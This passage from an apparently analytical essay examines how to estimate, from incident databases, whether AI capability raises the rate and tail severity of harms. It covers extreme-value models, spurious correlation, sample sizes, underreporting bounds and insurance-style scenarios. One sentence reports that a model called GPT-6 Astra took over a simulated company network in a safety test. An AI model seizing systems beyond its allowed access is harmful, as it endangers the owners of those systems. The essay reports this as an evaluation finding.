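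*Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) supports keeping ξ constant. It assumes that covariates change the tail's scale but not its shape, because ξ is the hardest feature of a tail to estimate and letting it vary complicates inference. Under this assumption, capability multiplies the frequency of very large losses by the same factor, whatever their size. The assumption also rules out the possibility that capability makes the tail heavier. Testing for that requires letting ξ vary, which takes far more data.

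### Two series that rise together

Capability, usage, attention and recorded harms have all increased over time. Any two series with strong trends will correlate. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that the Church of England's share of marriages and the number of deaths per 1,000 people had a correlation of 0.95 between 1866 and 1911, because both declined.

Ordinary significance tests do not protect against this. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A standard 5% test found a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. The test treats each month as independent evidence, but a random walk that is high one month will almost certainly be high the next.

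Analysts can instead compare monthly changes to test whether harm rises more than usual in months when capability does. This removes most of the problem with trends. But capability changes mainly when a developer releases a model, and usage and attention tend to jump in the same weeks.

Even if capability does affect harm, its effect is hard to separate from that of usage. When two covariates have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is larger than it would be for uncorrelated covariates by a factor of

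1/(1 − r²)

If capability and log usage have a correlation of 0.98, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − 0.9604) ≈ 25, so the standard errors are about five times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated. An estimated 11% to 35% rise in harm per additional point of capability would then widen to a range from a 26% fall to a 101% rise.

Treating usage as an offset avoids this loss of precision by assuming that harm is exactly proportional to use. If that assumption is wrong, as it may be for hurricane damage and property, the capability estimate will be biased. Trout and colleagues' usage index rose 19-fold between 2023 and 2025. If harm grows as usage raised to the power 0.8, harm per use falls by 45% over that period (19.26^−0.2 ≈ 0.55), even if capability has no effect. A regression with the offset would attribute this decline to capability and give it a misleadingly narrow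 interval.

### How many severe incidents the model needs

Since the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, an analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ξ₁ and ξ₂ at the 5% level needs about

k = 7.84 × [(1 + ξ₁)² + (1 + ξ₂)²] / (ξ₂ − ξ₁)²

exceedances in each period. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the power. For a rise from 0.5 to 0.8, k = 7.84 × (2.25 + 3.24)/0.09 ≈ 480.

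| Change between two periods | Exceedances needed |
|---|---|
| Rate of large losses rises by 50%, with equal usage | 80 and 120 |
| ξ rises from 0.5 to 1 | 200 in each |
| ξ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 480 in each |
| ξ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 3,800 in each |

The most severe tenth of the export contains about 150 incidents, covering all years and types of harm. If these were split evenly between two periods, a test would have about a 20% chance of detecting a rise in the tail's shape parameter from 0.5 to 0.8. For an 80% chance of detection, the parameter would have to rise from 0.5 to about 1.4.

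The database would need about 9,600 incidents for the top tenth to include 480 from each period. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has 1,600 incidents. Editors of the underlying database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. At that rate, reaching 9,600 would take more than 13 years. Collecting enough incidents of a single type of harm would take even longer.

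The difference between ξ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.8 is hard to detect but important. In a power law with ξ = 0.5, one exceedance in 10,000 is more than 100 times the threshold, compared with about one in 320 when ξ = 0.8. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) studies the chance of such errors with the Hill estimator. It finds that multiplying the estimate by a constant can reduce that chance at the expense of some bias, and that no comparable estimator based on the same largest losses does better without more bias. This would help an insurer that prefers to overestimate the tail, but it would not help determine whether the tail has changed.

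Evidence from related risks can stabilize the estimate of ξ. Suppose cyber losses give an estimate of about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 20 AI losses give an estimate of 0.6. The standard error of the AI estimate is 1.6/√20 ≈ 0.36, so a Bayesian average gives that estimate about 40% of the weight and yields 0.84. But cyber losses contain no measure of AI capability, so they can't be used to estimate how ξ changes with capability.

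For the foreseeable future, researchers can therefore use the database to test whether capability changes the rate of severe incidents, but not to usefully test whether it changes the shape of the tail.

### Designs that separate capability from usage

Data from situations in which capability and usage change separately would help distinguish their effects more than additional data from the same trend would. For example, when a developer releases its most capable model only to selected organisations, capability is high while usage stays low, which reduces the correlation between them.

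The low volume also means few severe harms will occur. If a restricted model handles 500,000 sessions without a severe incident, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about six per million. If the general rate is one per million, the restricted model could be five times as dangerous and still produce this result. The selected users are probably also more careful than the public. Near misses in the developer's logs are therefore likely to be more informative than published harms, provided the logs cover an older model used by the same organisations.

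Replacing a chatbot's default model gives much larger numbers, because millions of people move to the new model within days, before most of them have changed how often they use it. Suppose there are 100 recorded harms in the four weeks before a switch and 130 in the four weeks after, while usage grows by 4%. Recorded harms per use rise by 25%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 4% to a rise of 62%, so a clear result would require several switches.

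Developers usually change safeguards when they release a new model, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and a well-publicised release also attracts scrutiny. A gradual rollout allows a better comparison if the developer randomly chooses which users get the new model first, because both groups then use the product in the same weeks and under the same press coverage. The comparison still estimates the effect of the whole update, so separating capability from safeguards would require a third group that gets the old model with the new safeguards.

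Outside researchers can compare developers with a panel:

log(expected incidents) = log U + A + B + βC

Here A is a constant for each pair of developer and harm type, and B is a constant for each pair of month and harm type. A removes lasting differences between developers, such as stricter rules on image generation. B removes anything that affects all developers in the same month, such as a surge in press interest or a new method among criminals. The estimate of β then depends on whether a developer's incidents per use change when its models improve more than its competitors' models do.

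The export is small for this purpose. Six developers, the tracker's seven domains of risk and 36 months make 1,512 combinations, with about one incident for each. Many incidents will also have no identifiable developer, particularly scams in which nobody knows which tool the criminal used. B also can't remove attention that focuses on a single company after its latest release.

A useful check is to include a harm that capability should not affect. When a company that runs a chatbot loses customers' account data in an ordinary hack, the number of victims depends on how many customers it has, and press coverage depends partly on interest in AI. The model's reasoning ability should affect neither, unless the hackers used AI. If recorded leaks per use rise by 40% while recorded scams per use double, reporting or some other shared driver probably explains the 40%. After adjusting for that, the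 increase in scams per use is about 43% (2/1.4 ≈ 1.43).

The analyst can also include errors that better models should make less often. If capability matters in the expected way, these errors should fall while scams rise and data leaks stay level. A shared driver that raises all three by the same factor could not produce that pattern.

### Allowing for what nobody recorded

None of these designs can account for harms missing from the database. Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so widespread that the number of recorded incidents is a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm, even if the database counts some incidents twice. But recorded incidents can still grow faster than actual harms if the share that gets reported rises.

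Srivastava and Sah recommend the methods of the econometrician Charles Manski, who calculates the range of answers consistent with the data instead of assuming that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. If π₁ and π₂ are the shares of severe harms that become public in two periods, then

true growth = recorded growth × π₁/π₂

Suppose that recorded severe incidents rise from 40 to 100 while usage doubles, so the recorded rate per use grows by a factor of 1.25. If we know only that between 20% and 40% of severe harms become public in each period, the true factor could be between 0.63 and 2.5, so we can't tell whether harm per use rose or fell. If the share is between 80% and 100%, as it might be for deaths that lead to lawsuits, the range narrows to between 1.0 and 1.56. Counting only harms that are hard to hide may therefore be worth the loss of data.

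The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, addresses drivers that the analyst failed to measure. Suppose severe harm per use is RR times as common with more capable models. A hidden driver that is r times as common with those models, and itself multiplies harm by r, can create a ratio of at most r²/(2r − 1). Setting this equal to RR and solving for r gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

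The E-value is how strongly a shared driver must be related to both capability and harm to explain the whole result. When the risk ratio (RR) is below 1, the formula uses 1/RR instead.

E is 3.4 when RR is 2 and 1.8 when RR is 1.25. The analyst should also calculate E for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval around an estimate of 2 starts at 1.2, a driver with a strength of 1.7 would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect.

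An E-value of 3.4 would be reassuring in many medical studies, where few unmeasured factors are that strong, but it is less so for AI, because usage alone grew 19-fold in two years. If organised criminals were three times as active in periods with more capable models, and their activity tripled severe harm, this could account for a risk ratio of up to 9/5 = 1.8, reducing an observed ratio of 2 to as little as 1.1. The E-value doesn't cover selective reporting, which needs its own bounds. It also depends on which two capability levels the analyst compares, since a wider gap gives a larger risk ratio.

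### A threshold that nobody has crossed

A more fundamental objection is that all these methods estimate the effect of capability only within the range already observed, and some harms may become possible only above it. Suppose ξ is 0.5 for models with a capability score below 170 and 1.2 for models above it. If every incident so far involved a model below 170, the regression will correctly show no effect of capability on the shape. Ten times as many such incidents would narrow the interval around zero, but the forecast for the first model above 170 would still be wrong.

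Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a mathematical version of this idea. A parameter α, which could represent computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. Below a critical value α_c, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to another. In the main example, its distance from the safe state grows with √(α − α_c), and the loss grows with some power p of that distance. A loss above y then requires α to exceed

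α_c + constant × y^(2/p)

Perrier connects such crossings with heavy-tailed losses, but in this example crossing a threshold is not enough to produce them. If p is 2 and large values of α become exponentially rare, large losses also become rare enough that ξ is 0. The losses have a heavy tail only if α does. The paper's main theorem also requires the margin above α_c to shrink as losses grow, but in this formula the margin grows with them. The model uses no data and gives no evidence that AI has such a threshold. It does illustrate the statistical problem, which is that every loss observed below α_c is zero and so provides no information about losses above it.

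Tests can sometimes detect a new ability before it causes harm, as when GPT-6 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network. Such a result shows that an attack has become possible, but not how often anyone will attempt it or how much it will cost.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose estimating those quantities from scenarios. They use Nassim Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the tendency to treat the worst past event as the worst possible one. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, where experts can estimate their probability and cost.

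Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that US insurers already perform. In 2024 a federal terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specified street corner in Atlanta. The programme specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area affected, although no such attack has ever occurred. Under the proposal, an agency would write similar accounts of AI catastrophes, such as a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York's subway. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and loss, taking account of any real events in the meantime. The agency would publish the combined estimates and write the next scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, and think that detailed accounts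 can reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency.

Scenario estimates can easily outweigh the incident data. Suppose a tail model fitted to past incidents gives an expected loss of $50 million a year. A scenario with a yearly probability of one in 1,000 and a cost of $100 billion adds $100 million. If underwriters' probabilities range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the scenario adds between $10 million and $1 billion. Publishing the scenario estimates separately would let readers see how much of the total depends on judgement.

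The method has other limits. A detailed scenario is less likely than the general type of event it illustrates, so the probability of one subway attack understates the probability of chemical attacks in general. People will also fail to imagine some catastrophes. The mathematical framework assumes that the average loss per catastrophe is finite, which excludes tails with ξ of 1 or more, such as those estimated for nuclear accidents and shared cyber events.

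Scenarios could still provide the comparison that past incidents lack. Underwriters could estimate each scenario's probability twice, once assuming the available models fail a specified test and once assuming they pass it, while holding the number of users fixed. The ratio of the two probabilities would be their estimate of the effect of capability at fixed usage. They could then repeat the second estimate with the number of users they expect a more capable model to attract, which would add the effect of greater adoption.
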